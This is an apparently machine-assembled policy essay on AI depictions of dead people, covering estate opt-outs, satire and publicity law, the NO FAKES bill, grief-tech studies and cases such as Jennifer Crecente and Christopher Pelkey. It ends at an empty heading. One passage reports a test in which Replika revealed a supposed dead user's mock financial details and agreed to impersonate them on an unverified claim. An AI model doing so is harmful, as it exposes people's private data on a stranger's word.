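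People without estates are the largest group that an opt-out leaves unprotected. The BBC's *OpenAI stops 'disrespectful' Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes* quotes the AI expert Henry Ajder, who said that many dead people "don't have well known and well resourced estates to represent them". He doesn't want people who weren't famous to be depicted without restriction. An opt-out does not protect an anonymous Holocaust victim whose whole family also died, and a fixed period of protection starting at death would have ended decades ago. A registry would help only if someone else, such as a museum or a public prosecutor, could register them. Spain already lets its public prosecutor act for dead people who have no surviving relatives.

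A fixed period protects people who died recently. It would have covered Dolly Parton from the first day, before her family had time to write to anyone. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in the Mitterrand case that relatives have a stronger claim soon after a death. But the rule would also block requests from the widow and from the parents of Joaquin Oliver, who wanted an avatar of their murdered son for their gun control campaign. If the company made an exception for families, it would again have to check standing and choose between rival heirs.

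A registry would mainly reduce work. King's estate would not have to repeat its request to every developer, and a family that could not afford Loti would have only one form to fill in. California already has a public register where people can record a claim to a dead celebrity's rights, but it doesn't show which depictions they would accept. Mistakes and abuses would be more serious with a shared registry, because a wrongful entry would affect every participating developer at once. People who run an open model at home could ignore the registry.

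Estates often have money at stake in a dead person's reputation. In 2019 Michael Jackson's estate sued HBO over *Leaving Neverland*, a documentary in which two men said he had abused them as children. The estate relied on a 1992 contract. Under an opt-out without exceptions, it could block an AI-made re-enactment or a satirical cartoon by asking, without needing a contract or a judge.

OpenAI's statement that families should have control also made no exception for rulers. Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who became president of the Philippines in 2022, is the son of the country's former dictator. Read literally, OpenAI's principle would have let him stop satire about martial law under his father. The European Court of Human Rights refused to help Stalin's grandson suppress criticism of Stalin, but a company could grant a similar request without any public hearing.

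A company can know what a dead person wanted only if that person left instructions. Robin Williams reportedly left a trust document that restricts the exploitation of his image until 2039. Sora's users depicted him anyway, which suggests that instructions achieve little unless companies can find them. Most people leave no instructions, and informal remarks are hard to apply. When Parton said she hoped nobody could ever replicate her, she may have been thinking of concerts, not cartoons or school projects.

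A dead person's instructions deserve a lot of weight when the request is for an endorsement, a new performance or a chatbot that speaks as them, but much less when it is for criticism. Living people aren't entitled to forbid unflattering cartoons of themselves, and it would be odd if death gave them that power. A company could apply the same limit to heirs, letting them block advertisements and clips that viewers would take for real, but not a cartoon of Marcos or a clearly labelled film about his prisons.

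## What separates historical, educational and satirical depictions from degrading ones?

A company that lets estates block fake footage but not cartoons or history films has to be able to tell these apart. People usually do it by purpose, and definitions can start there:

- A historical depiction shows a dead person as they were, or plausibly were, and lets the audience find out what its maker invented.
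- An educational depiction helps an audience learn something specific, and its inventions don't mislead them about that subject.
- A satirical depiction uses exaggeration or invention to criticise or mock someone or something, in a way that a reasonable viewer would recognise.
- A degrading depiction treats the person as an object of contempt, for example by exposing them sexually, mutilating them or reducing them to a stereotype.

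Whether a depiction is degrading depends on how it treats the person, while whether it is historical, educational or satirical depends mostly on its purpose, so a single work can easily be both degrading and one of the others. Depicting Thatcher as a vampire satirizes a politician whose opponents accused her of draining the life out of industrial towns, but it also turns a dead woman into a bloodsucking monster. Savage caricature degrades people on purpose, so requiring satire to be dignified would rule out most of it.

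A documentary can deceive its audience while treating its subject with great respect, and a horrifying picture may degrade nobody. In 1955 white men in Mississippi beat and shot Emmett Till, a fourteen-year-old Black boy. His mother, Mamie Till-Mobley, insisted on an open casket and let *Jet* magazine publish photographs of his disfigured face because she wanted people to see what the killers had done. Generating an image of the same injuries as a joke would be quite different, although descriptions of the two pictures might be nearly identical.

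### Eight features in place of one scale

It seems better to ask several separate questions about a depiction than to place it on a single scale from respectful to degrading, because President Trump's invented walk with Dolly Parton would count as harmless on that scale.

| Feature | What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Could a viewer take this for a real photograph or recording? | Convincing fakes can enter the historical record |
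| Asserted fact | Does it present the scene as something that happened? | A false claim can mislead people even when the picture is crude |
| Documented conduct | Does good evidence show that the person said or did this? | An accurate scene adds no falsehood about them |
| Public acts | Is it about what the person did in public life? | People need to be able to criticise those who had power |
| Sexual or gory content | Does it show sex, nudity, injury or a corpse? | It can cause relatives severe distress, and the person can't consent |
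| Ridicule of a group | Does it mock people for their race, religion or something similar? | It insults living members of the group |
| Commercial use | Does it sell or promote something? | It can imply an endorsement and take income from the heirs |
| Time since death | Is anyone alive who knew the person? | Relatives' grief ends eventually, though other objections may not |

A depiction's realism is often a poor guide to whether it is presented as fact. Viewers of a feature film with a digital Lincoln know that nobody filmed him, however good the effects are, whereas a rough drawing captioned as a leaked courtroom sketch is presented as fact. Documentation doesn't justify every depiction either. A realistic video of Diana dying in her car crash would be cruel to her sons and would teach viewers almost nothing, even though the crash is thoroughly documented.

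The features also show why two bad requests can need different remedies. Diana's confession is objectionable mainly because it realistically shows her saying something she never said, so a permanent label would fix much of the problem. A label would do little to make the demeaning clip of Martin Luther King Jr. less insulting.

### How American courts draw the line

The artist Gary Saderup sold lithographs and T-shirts with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a slapstick trio who had all died, and the company that owned their rights sued him. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court had to reconcile the right of publicity with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It borrowed from copyright law the question of whether a work is "transformative", meaning that it adds significant new expression to what it takes. The judges asked whether the celebrity's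 likeness was one of the "raw materials" of an original work or its "very sum and substance".

Saderup lost because the court thought his skill served only to make a portrait, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court rules Three Stooges T-shirts are not protected art* (2001). But the ruling also limited heirs' control, since the right of publicity is an economic right and does not let them censor portrayals they dislike. The court reasoned that a fan who wants an ordinary portrait won't buy a parody instead, so parodies rarely reduce the heirs' sales. It approved an earlier decision that protected trading cards caricaturing baseball players, and it drew on a 1981 case in which a federal court sided with Elvis Presley's estate against an impersonator's stage show. Two years later, in *Winter v. DC Comics*, the California Supreme Court applied the same test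 and protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-worm villains.

The transformative test works well for the vampire Thatcher but badly for the teacher's Lincoln, because a good recreation of the Gettysburg Address is supposed to be literal. The same problem arose with *Feud*, a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played the actress Olivia de Havilland, who was still alive and sued. The trial judge let the case go ahead, partly because the programme had tried to portray her realistically. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *De Havilland v. FX* (2018), objecting that on this reasoning "the more realistic the portrayal, the more actionable the expressive work would be". That would penalise careful historical drama. But viewers of *Feud* could tell that they were watching an actress play de Havilland, whereas viewers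 of a digital replica can't see that the performance isn't real. Realism alone is a poor reason to forbid a depiction, but it becomes a much better one when combined with a false claim of fact.

Another distinction comes from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a US Supreme Court case about a rap version of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The court said that parody mocks the work it borrows from, while satire borrows a work to mock something else. A parodist has to copy some of the original for people to get the joke, but a satirist could often have used other material and so needs a further reason for copying. The case was about copyright in a song, but the same reasoning applies to a person's likeness. A cartoonist attacking Thatcher's policies needs to depict her, whereas someone who makes her complain about today's mobile phone companies could have used anybody.

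Satire can still deserve protection. *Comedy III* expressly extends protection to fiction, factual reporting and social criticism as well as parody. The distinction between parody and satire mainly helps explain why some satirical uses look more like using a famous performer without paying.

*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) is the best precedent for defending offensive depictions. *Hustler* had printed a mock liquor advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. A jury found that no reader could reasonably have taken this as fact, but it awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award, holding that public figures can't recover for such distress unless the publisher made a false statement of fact, either knowing it was false or recklessly ignoring that possibility. The justices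 refused to make "outrageousness" the test because jurors could then punish speech according to their own tastes.

Falwell was alive, so *Hustler v. Falwell* doesn't decide what a dead person's relatives can claim. It is still a good argument against a rule that forbids whatever seems degrading, because a company's reviewers, like jurors, may judge by their own tastes. But the decision relied on readers recognising the joke. The text was absurd and appeared in a magazine known for such things, while someone who came across a convincing video of the same scene would have far fewer signs that it was a joke.

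The First Amendment restrains governments and courts, not private companies. A developer may lawfully refuse to generate satire that no court could punish, so its own definition of satire matters more in practice than the constitutional one.

### The exceptions in four laws and bills

Legislators who created rights against digital replicas knew they would conflict with satire and history, so they wrote exceptions. The table compares the exceptions in the California statute (as reproduced by CounselStack), the New York law (as summarised by Levi and colleagues), the committee's version of the NO FAKES bill, and the Danish draft of July 2025.

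| | California | New York | NO FAKES bill | Danish draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and politics | News, public affairs and sports; political campaigns | News, public affairs and sports; political campaigns | "Bona fide" news, public affairs and sports, if the replica is the subject or materially relevant to it | No separate exception named |
| Satire and criticism | Comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody | Commentary, criticism, satire and parody | "Bona fide" satire, parody, commentary, criticism and scholarship, if the use is "consistent with the public interest" | Caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and criticism of society or of the powerful, unless it is seriously harmful misinformation |
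| Documentary and history | Allowed with some fiction, unless the maker means to pass it off as an authentic recording and succeeds | Allowed, including docudrama, except in live musical performances | Allowed with some fiction, unless it creates a false impression of authenticity | No separate exception named |

The documentary exceptions in California and in the federal bill are similar but treat intent differently. A director who honestly but wrongly expected the audience to recognize a replica would keep the California exception and could lose the federal one. The federal version serves the public better, because viewers end up with the same false belief whether or not the director meant to mislead them, but California's gives more protection to film-makers who make an honest mistake.

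An earlier draft of California's AB 1836, which the state's Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have allowed satire, news and similar uses only to the extent that the First Amendment protected them. The enacted text has no such condition, so someone sued over a satirical replica in California can rely on its purpose without also winning a constitutional argument.

The federal bill treats teachers most favorably. Manatt lists exclusions for accredited nonprofit educational institutions and for nonprofit libraries and archives among the main additions in 2026. The educational exclusion covers employees acting within their jobs and applies only if the institution has no commercial purpose. A schoolteacher could probably show a class a replica of King without asking his estate. A company selling history videos to schools would have to qualify under the exceptions for scholarship or documentary.

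The U.S. Senate bill's exceptions for news, satire, documentary and other uses do not apply to any replica that depicts sexually explicit conduct. A realistic video of *Hustler*'s joke about Falwell that showed the sex would not qualify for an exception, even if its maker called it a parody.

Denmark's draft sets a different kind of limit. According to Mondaq, it protects satirical imitations unless they amount to misinformation that could seriously threaten other people's rights or significant interests. The culture ministry gives life, health, privacy, reputation and property as examples, and links the danger to confusion caused by a realistic imitation. A comedian's convincing video of a dead doctor telling diabetics to stop taking insulin could lose its protection as satire because a viewer might believe it and die. Diana's confession might also lose protection if it threatened her sons'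 reputations. The vampire Thatcher would keep its protection because nobody would act on it.

The draft refers to harm to "other persons", so it seems to offer less protection against a cruel spoof that targets only the dead person and harms no one else. *Hustler* would lead to roughly the same result. The exception in Denmark's bill of October 2026 may differ in its details.

### Would NO FAKES protect satire?

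When Senator Ted Cruz blocked the NO FAKES bill in September 2026, one of his examples was *The Onion*, a website that publishes deadpan fake news. Raw Story reports that Cruz offered to keep working on the bill with its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* notes that two other Republican senators, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, had also raised First Amendment concerns in committee.

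Blackburn replied that the bill would not threaten free speech and described it as a tool against scams. Her Democratic co-sponsor Chris Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". They rely largely on the bill's written exceptions to defend it. Daily Journal's *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound*, which defends an earlier version, argues that listing satire, parody and the other protected uses leaves no uncertainty about them. It adds that courts have long upheld copyright and trademark law, which also restrict expression.

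One of the critics' two complaints is about the wording of the exceptions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the exceptions form a closed list and that the conditions "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest" appear nowhere in the First Amendment. It fears that anyone offended by a joke will argue that the joke was made in bad faith. It cites Senator Peter Welch, who said in the committee's debate that the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, one of the bill's House sponsors, because the advertisement "was not satire". Reason reports that research libraries made a related point about an earlier version of the bill. They said a fixed list gives certainty about the uses on it but lacks the flexibility of copyright's fair use rule, under which judges weigh each case.

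The sponsors' reading of the wording is more convincing for clear cases. The phrase about the public interest most naturally refers to the public's general interest in having satire, not a requirement that each joke benefit the public. Judges also tend to read statutes in ways that avoid conflict with the Constitution. The critics have a stronger argument about unusual cases, such as a surreal artwork that mocks nothing in particular and isn't historical. California's exceptions have the same gap.

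The other complaint is that most disputes would never reach a judge. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, calls the likely result a "heckler's veto". A website that receives a notice has to guess whether a clip is satire, and the cheapest response is to take it down. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology signed the same letter of protest as EFF. Techdirt's *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed*, which discusses an earlier version of the bill, calls the exceptions "cold comfort" for people who can't afford to litigate.

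Some of the criticism overstates what the current bill requires. The bill reserves its maximum penalty of $750,000 per work for services that made no good-faith effort to follow the removal rules, but EFF warns that services could face penalties that high for a wrong guess. The committee's text requires sites to find only exact copies of a file named in a notice, whereas the Cato Institute describes broad filters that would find every clip containing a replica.

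Even so, the prediction about takedowns is believable. The Cato Institute cites studies of the similar system for copyright, which found that 5% to 70% of notices were false or improper. That range is too wide to forecast a rate for replicas, but even 5% would mean many wrongful removals on a large site. A dead politician's heirs could send a takedown form after considering in good faith whether a sketch was satire, without having to prove that it wasn't. The comedian would then need a notary to respond.

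### Carlin, Bourdain and van Gogh

In January 2024 the hosts of the podcast *Dudesy* released *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*, an hour of new stand-up in an imitation of Carlin's voice. The routines covered mass shootings, artificial intelligence and other subjects in the news long after his death in 2008. They opened the special with a notice that it was an impersonation. They presented it as the work of an AI, but after Carlin's estate sued, a spokeswoman said that one of them, Chad Kultgen, had written it. In the settlement, the hosts agreed not to use Carlin's voice or image again without the estate's approval.

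The estate objected to somebody else performing as Carlin. The special imitated his voice realistically but did not claim to be a lost recording, and it was not sexual or gory. The court in the Elvis impersonator case had treated imitating a performer's act as perhaps the best reason for having a right of publicity, since the imitator takes the activity that made the performer famous. *Campbell* also supports the estate's objection, because the jokes were about modern America and not about Carlin, so the hosts could have told them in their own voices.

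California's newer exception might nevertheless protect a special like this one because the special is satire. Read literally, the exception would let anyone use a replica of a dead satirist to perform new satire indefinitely, while a dead singer's heirs could still stop a replica from performing new love songs. A court could avoid that odd result by asking whether the satirical point requires the replica. Of the eight features, only commercial use comes close to describing what was wrong here, and it is an imperfect fit because a free imitation could also crowd out Carlin's own recordings.

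*Roadrunner* (2021), Morgan Neville's documentary about the chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain, raises nearly the opposite problem. Neville used software to imitate the voice of Bourdain, who had died in 2018, reading a few lines he had written but never recorded, including part of a bleak email to a friend. The film didn't disclose this. When Helen Rosner of *The New Yorker* asked about it, Neville revealed the technique and added, "We can have a documentary-ethics panel about it later." Neville said people close to Bourdain had approved, but Bourdain's widow, Ottavia Busia, publicly denied having said he would have been fine with it.

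Every word was Bourdain's own and the film was affectionate, but he never spoke these lines aloud, and speaking is also conduct. The weary, sad tone viewers heard came from software and a director's choices. The depiction is realistic and asserts a small undocumented fact, that Bourdain said the lines. They would probably fall outside the federal bill's documentary exception, because they gave the impression of an authentic recording.

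The defect was easy to fix. *The Andy Warhol Diaries* (2022), a documentary series, also used an artificial voice to read a dead man's private writing, but it disclosed this near the beginning and had permission from the foundation that controls Warhol's legacy. People may still dislike having a machine read someone's diary, but they can't say the series misled them.

Museums have gone further and let visitors question a replica of the dead person. In 2023 the Musée d'Orsay in Paris offered a talking version of Vincent van Gogh, based on about 900 of his letters, alongside an exhibition of his last paintings. *The New York Times* reported that hundreds of visitors asked why he had killed himself, and that the developers had learned to steer such conversations towards resilience. The replica told one visitor to "cling to life".

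That was a responsible thing to tell a stranger who might be suicidal, but it was poor history. Van Gogh's letters can't fully explain his death, and the exhibit filled the gap with an uplifting message. The persona's realism did little harm, because nobody mistook the screen for the painter. The danger was that it presented the message as fact in a museum, where people expect to learn what is true. By the definition above, the persona was educational about the letters but misleading about the suicide.

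A chatbot app called Historical Figures, which its developer promoted for teaching, drew much harsher criticism the same year. Reporters found that its simulations of Nazi leaders disowned or played down their crimes. The answers were polite and flattered the men depicted, but they insulted the victims and would have misinformed any pupil who relied on them.

### When the purpose is invisible

Definitions based on purpose seem useless to a model that can't observe a user's purpose. A teacher and a propagandist might use exactly the same words to request a realistic video of Martin Luther King Jr.'s 1963 arrest in Birmingham. If the model asks what the video is for, the propagandist can say it is for a class, and anyone who wants a demeaning clip can call it satire.

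A depiction made for an honest purpose may later be used to deceive. For example, a comedian posts a fake newsreel on a comedy channel, and someone else cuts off the title and reposts it as real. The committee's changes to the NO FAKES bill partly address this. As introduced, the bill's satire exception covered replicas "produced or used" for satire, and the committee deleted "produced or". The law would then judge whoever reposted the clip by their own use of it, so the comedian's intentions would not protect them.

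The bill's removal system is less able to distinguish the sketch from the deceptive repost, because a clip has the same digital fingerprint whatever its title. If the estate sends a notice about the repost and the comedian later uploads the sketch again, the site would have to remove that new copy too, though the original upload could stay online.

A reviewer can judge a good deal about a depiction without knowing anyone's purpose. Justia's *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2003) quotes a ruling that courts can often decide whether a work is transformative "simply by viewing the work in question" and comparing it with the person's actual likeness. A reviewer can judge a generated clip in much the same way, because realism, nudity and gore are visible in the frames. Most ridicule of a group is visible too, although the reviewer may need to know the stereotype to recognise it.

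Assessing some other features requires knowledge of the person depicted, but not of the user. A reviewer or a model can check when King died and whether the police arrested him in Birmingham. Because they did, the video shows documented conduct regardless of who requested it. The propagandist may receive the same accurate clip as the teacher, but that is much less worrying than receiving an invented one. Deciding whether a cartoon concerns Thatcher's public acts takes some judgement, but the evidence is again in the picture and the historical record.

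Whether a clip is presented as fact or used commercially is harder to judge, because both can change after the model generates it. A satirist can reduce the first problem by putting the joke in the picture itself. Fangs on Thatcher, for example, remain when somebody crops out the caption. A useful test is whether a stranger who saw the clip without its title, account name or surrounding comments would still recognise that the event never happened.

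Under this test, a model would refuse realistic scenes with no sign of invention, which would block some good satire about the dead that depends on briefly fooling people. *The Onion* argued in a 2022 brief to the US Supreme Court that parody loses its force if it is labeled as parody at the start. The brief supported an Ohio man whom police had arrested over a parody of their department's Facebook page. A satirist whose request was refused could still write the joke as an article, draw it, or make the scene obviously absurd, though it might not be as funny.

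## What should happen when the dead person was private?

Although a model can look up whether the police arrested Martin Luther King Jr. in Birmingham, it can't look up what a widow's late husband thought of talking machines or whether his mother would be appalled to hear one speak in his voice.

Rules built around fame don't help much when the dead person was private. A model can't produce the person's face from a name alone, and no estate has put the person on a list. The requester, often a relative, supplies all the material for the depiction, such as photographs and voicemails. But a stranger can upload a photograph copied from an obituary, and it looks the same as a relative's upload.

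A company that has thought only about public figures is likely to mishandle requests to depict private people who have died. It may let anyone animate them because they weren't public figures, or it may apply its rule for living people and refuse a widow's request to depict her husband because he can't consent.

### How much the simulation invents

*Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) defines a generative ghost as an AI agent that represents a dead person and can produce new material in character. The paper contrasts these agents with simpler chatbots such as Fredbot, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil made from the papers of his late father, Fred. Fredbot answers only with exact quotations from those papers, whereas a generative ghost of Fred could give an opinion on something that happened after his death, such as last month's election.

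"Generative Ghosts" describes seven ways in which AI ghosts can differ, and provenance matters most here. A first-party ghost is made by the person it represents, perhaps while planning for death. A third-party ghost is made by someone else, such as a relative, an employer or a stranger, with or without the dead person's authorisation. The widow's recording and a stranger's chatbot of her husband would both be third-party, so telling them apart also requires knowing the maker's relationship to him and what he had agreed to.

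Ghosts also differ in whether they speak as the dead person, which Morris and Brubaker call reincarnation, or about the person, as an acknowledged representation. Morris and Brubaker suspect that a reincarnation of Abraham Lincoln is less risky than one of a friend or relative. A ghost can stay as the person was or keep changing, so parents who lost a five-year-old could have a simulation that is always five or one that grows up. One person can also have several ghosts, as when two daughters each build a version of their mother. The remaining differences are whether the simulation began before the death, whether it has a body, and whether it represents a human or an animal.

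Judging by the risks to reputation that Morris and Brubaker list, a bedtime story seems to be an easy case. A ghost might reveal something true that the dead person had hidden, such as an affair, or a sexual orientation that the model inferred from old messages. It might also make up something false, or keep reminding the family of a bad temper they would otherwise have half forgotten. A model that reads a published story in the husband's voice can hardly do any of this, because someone else wrote every word, but all of these risks arise if a chatbot answers his daughter when she asks why he was always at work.

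*Generative Ghosts* is a conceptual paper with no data from users. It suggests that private and public people may need different policies, but it doesn't specify a policy for private people.

### Why a yes is not enough

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *Beloved Afterlives* that consent alone can't govern simulations of dead people, because it settles who had authority when the simulation was created, and the simulation keeps changing afterward. The company may replace the underlying model, or relatives may inherit control. The messages the simulation learned from also include other people's words, and a private clip may end up in a public feed.

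One of their cases is Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer and recorded 300 phrases so that a company called Eternos could build a speaking version of him. He clearly agreed to this. But his wife was unsure whether she would use it after he died, and its answers would come partly from commercial language models, so a listener couldn't easily tell which answers went beyond what he had recorded.

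Shi and DiFranzo also audited the public pages of 93 services. Most took the uploader's word that they were entitled to make the simulation. Of the 53 services devoted to dead people, 51 gave no information, or only vague or generic information, about consent and authority, 49 about how to object, and 45 about how to delete or export the material. One researcher coded the pages, which were mostly in English, and opened no accounts, so some services may have good procedures that only customers can see. Shi and DiFranzo reply that a dead person's sister who comes across the chatbot isn't a customer and can't see those procedures either, which seems fair.

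One proposal, called affected-party standing, would let people whose photographs, messages or family role are involved require the provider to accept an objection, preserve the disputed material, state on what authority the simulation exists and explain its decision. It would not give them an automatic veto. The proposal suits a subscription chatbot better than a general-purpose model. If a widow uses a general-purpose model to make one recording and saves it on her phone, there is no continuing service to challenge.

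The argument also applies to consent but not to refusal, a difference Shi and DiFranzo don't dwell on. Later changes can make consent out of date, because the person agreed to something else. But if the husband had said he never wanted a machine to speak as him, a better model or a new owner would hardly have changed his mind.

### What chatbot companies do with dead users' data

People now leave behind years of conversations with chatbots, which would be rich material for a persona. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) reviewed the privacy policies of general assistants, companion apps and mental health chatbots. The policies gave living users ways to delete their data but offered the dead little protection. Older technology companies have at least some procedure for dead users' data. Apple, for example, lets users name a contact who can reach some of their files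 with an access key and a death certificate.

The three researchers then ran a small test on ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app, using six accounts in total. They gave each account invented personal details, including a mock credit card number, and a day later told the chatbot that the account belonged to a friend who had died. ChatGPT refused to reveal the friend's details or pretend to be the friend, but it indicated that anyone with access to the account could have the chats deleted without proof of death. Replika revealed the personal and financial details and agreed to play the friend.

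Six accounts are too few to rank the two products, and both have probably changed since. But the test does show how little information a chatbot has to work with, since neither system could detect that no friend had died. ChatGPT's refusal to play the friend looks prudent here, but refusing the widow's request in the same way would be a mistake if the specification allowed it.

van Kempen and colleagues want companies to adopt three principles: deletion after death, including removal of the data's influence on models; inheritance, so that chosen heirs can control the data or receive its value; and limits on use to purposes the person agreed to. They cite a survey of 2,749 people in Japan, many of whom wanted their data deleted after death. Only about 20% would allow commercial use of it, even if someone paid them while they were alive. Companies should therefore be slow to read silence as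 permission, at least when they stand to make money.

### Four cases

Jennifer Crecente was a high school senior in Austin, Texas, when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. In October 2024, a Google alert led her father, Drew, to a new profile of her on Character.AI, a service where users create chatbots and talk to them. Somebody had made a chatbot persona of her, with her full name, her yearbook photograph and a false biography, according to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024). Loh reports in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that her father had never agreed to it. After a public outcry, Character.AI acknowledged that the persona broke its rules.

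The character had received 69 inquiries before it was taken down, The Daily Dot reported, while popular characters on the service have had more than 20 million. A safeguard that looked for famous names or large audiences would have missed it. Her father also demanded that the company block any further attempt to recreate her, but a family can request that kind of opt-out only after the damage has happened. Yet there were signs at the outset, since someone had supplied a teenager's real full name and photograph, and a web search would have turned up the murder. That seems enough for a model to decline without asking for proof, unless the user gave some reason for wanting her in particular.

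Christopher Pelkey's case is harder because his sister, Stacey Wales, made his avatar. She wrote the words it spoke at the sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas, who had shot Pelkey, and she told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she meant them to sway the judge. The avatar began by saying that it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. The Public's Radio's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* reports that the family's lawyer hesitated at first because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court. Although the avatar offered forgiveness, the judge imposed ten and a half years, more than prosecutors had sought, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*.

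Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that, on appeal, the state and the family argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos shown at such hearings. The judges disagreed and ordered a new sentencing, although the conviction stands. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the judges accepted the video's genuine footage but objected to the synthetic part because it presented what the sister imagined as if it came directly from Pelkey. They wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

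Wales told Gault that she is ready to read the same script aloud at the new hearing. The court objected that the words appeared to be her brother's, and that objection wouldn't apply if she presented them as what she believes he would have felt. A model asked to make such a video could offer to help her write that kind of statement. But the ruling concerned fairness to a man facing prison, and it doesn't suggest that the family would have been wrong to play the video at a memorial service.

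Recreating the voices of shooting victims raises the same problem of attribution, but with less at stake for any one listener. In February 2024, gun-control campaigners and bereaved families recreated the voices of six people who had died by gunfire, and a website called the Shotline let visitors send the recordings to members of Congress as phone calls. Joaquin Oliver's parents took part, and their son's recording included an explanation that they had used AI to recreate his voice. A member of Congress can discount a message that openly comes from grieving parents, and no defendant's sentence depended on the calls.

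Still, Oliver was 17, and nobody can be sure he would have lent his voice to a campaign. Some people will think his parents are the best judges of that, and others will think no one should attribute political demands to a dead teenager. A company has to apply whichever view it takes consistently. If it helps the Olivers because they are his parents, it also has to help parents who want their murdered son to argue for looser gun laws.

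In 2023, TikTok accounts with no connection to the families posted clips in which likenesses of murdered children described their own deaths in childish voices. One of the children was James Bulger, a two-year-old whom two older boys killed in Liverpool in 1993, and his mother condemned the videos. Almost nothing justifies these clips. They were made for views, news reports had already covered the facts, and the victims' living parents could come across them.

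YouTube responded in January 2024 by banning realistic simulations in which dead minors or victims of deadly violence describe their deaths. Read literally, the ban also covers the Shotline recordings. A platform that can verify who the parents are could fix this by making an exception for them. A model that can't verify a user's typed claim to be a parent might do better to refuse everyone a realistic first-person account of a killing and offer one told by a narrator instead, though that would disappoint families like the Olivers.

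### What is known about mourners

Studies of people who use these tools in grief are few and small. *The "Conversation" about Loss* (Anna Xygkou, Panote Siriaraya and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten mourners who had used chatbots. Some had talked to a simulation of the person they had lost, while others used the chatbot as a listener, a friend or a kind of coach. They valued being able to talk without burdening anyone or feeling judged. All ten had chosen to use a chatbot, so the sample could easily be missing people who found the idea repellent, or who tried it once and felt worse. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how the ten would have done without a chatbot.

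Individual reactions vary. A South Korean mother who met a virtual version of her young daughter for a television documentary described the meeting as a short but very happy time. The musician Laurie Anderson, who has a chatbot based on her late partner Lou Reed, told *The Guardian* in 2024, with a laugh, that she was "sadly addicted" to it. When Eugenia Kuyda opened her chatbot of Roman Mazurenko to the public, his friends and family had mixed reactions, according to Morris and Brubaker.

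Older research on grief is only partly relevant. Many mourners talk to the dead at a grave or write to them on a memorial page, and psychologists generally regard this as healthy. But Morris and Brubaker point out that the dead don't normally answer, so nobody knows whether the finding still holds when they seem to. They worry that a simulation which sends notifications would pull people back into mourning when they are trying to get on with their lives. They also warn of a "second death" when a service closes. Jaime Banks found some support for that fear in 2024, in a study showing that some users of a companion app grieved when it shut down.

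Shi and DiFranzo still treated the effects on users as an open question in August 2026. The evidence doesn't justify refusing adults because the tools are bad for them, or promising them comfort. It is weakest for children. An adult can decide that the voice isn't really the dead person, but a five-year-old may not be able to, and the widow knows her child far better than a model does.

### What a model can reasonably check

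A general-purpose model can't verify a user's claimed relationship to the dead person. It could ask for a death certificate, but those are easy to forge, and few people would want to upload one to a chatbot a week after a funeral. It also can't confirm that the person is dead. A man could upload his former girlfriend's voice, say she has died, and ask for a recording in which she forgives him. This danger hardly arises with celebrities, because their deaths make the news. For private people, it is a good reason to give more weight to what the output could do than to who is asking. A stranger who lies to get a bedtime story in a dead person's voice gains little, but a recording of the same voice asking a bank to move money, or confessing to an affair, would be harmful whoever asked for it and whether or not the speaker was alive.

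A claim of kinship still has some use because it explains an otherwise odd request, and it often comes with supporting detail, such as private voice notes that a stranger would be unlikely to have. The model can accept such a claim without proof when the request is gentle, but it shouldn't treat the claim as a reason to fulfill a cruel request.

If the widow mentions that her husband hated the idea, the model should say that this counts against making the recording. If she doesn't mention his wishes, it's probably unnecessary to ask about them for one story, but worth asking before creating a chatbot that will speak as him for years. If she doesn't know what he wanted, that shouldn't by itself rule out her request, because most people never discuss it.

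The most useful question to put to the user is who will see or hear the result. It is easy to answer, doesn't ask about the loss, and can change what the model should do. The same photograph may become a recording for one child, a tribute at a funeral, a video for a judge or a clip for TikTok. Users can lie about the audience, but most relatives have no reason to. Their answer lets the model suggest something more suitable, such as a visible label for a public tribute or a statement in the relative's own name for a court.

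If the account settings or the conversation suggest that a ten-year-old is alone and asking the model to be her dead father, the model shouldn't take on the role. It can talk with her about him and encourage her to involve an adult who knew him. Her mother's request for a fixed recording is different because an adult stays in charge of when the child hears it and what happens afterwards.

The model will rarely learn that another relative objects, because that relative isn't in the conversation. If the user mentions that the dead person's brother objects, for example, the model can suggest talking to him first or keeping the recording private. Otherwise the company has to give him a way to complain. What he can reasonably demand depends on how widely the depiction has been shared. He has a strong case for having a public video temporarily taken down while someone reviews it. His case against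 a recording that his sister-in-law plays at bedtime is much weaker, and the company would have to intrude on her home to act on it.

Even a sensible question is a burden to someone who is grieving. A model almost never needs to ask how the person died, or to warn a mother about unhealthy grief when she asks it to make her son smile in an old photograph and has said nothing to cause concern. A portrait painter would ask her which photograph she liked best and perhaps where she meant to hang the picture.

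## How could the rule be written so that a model can apply it?

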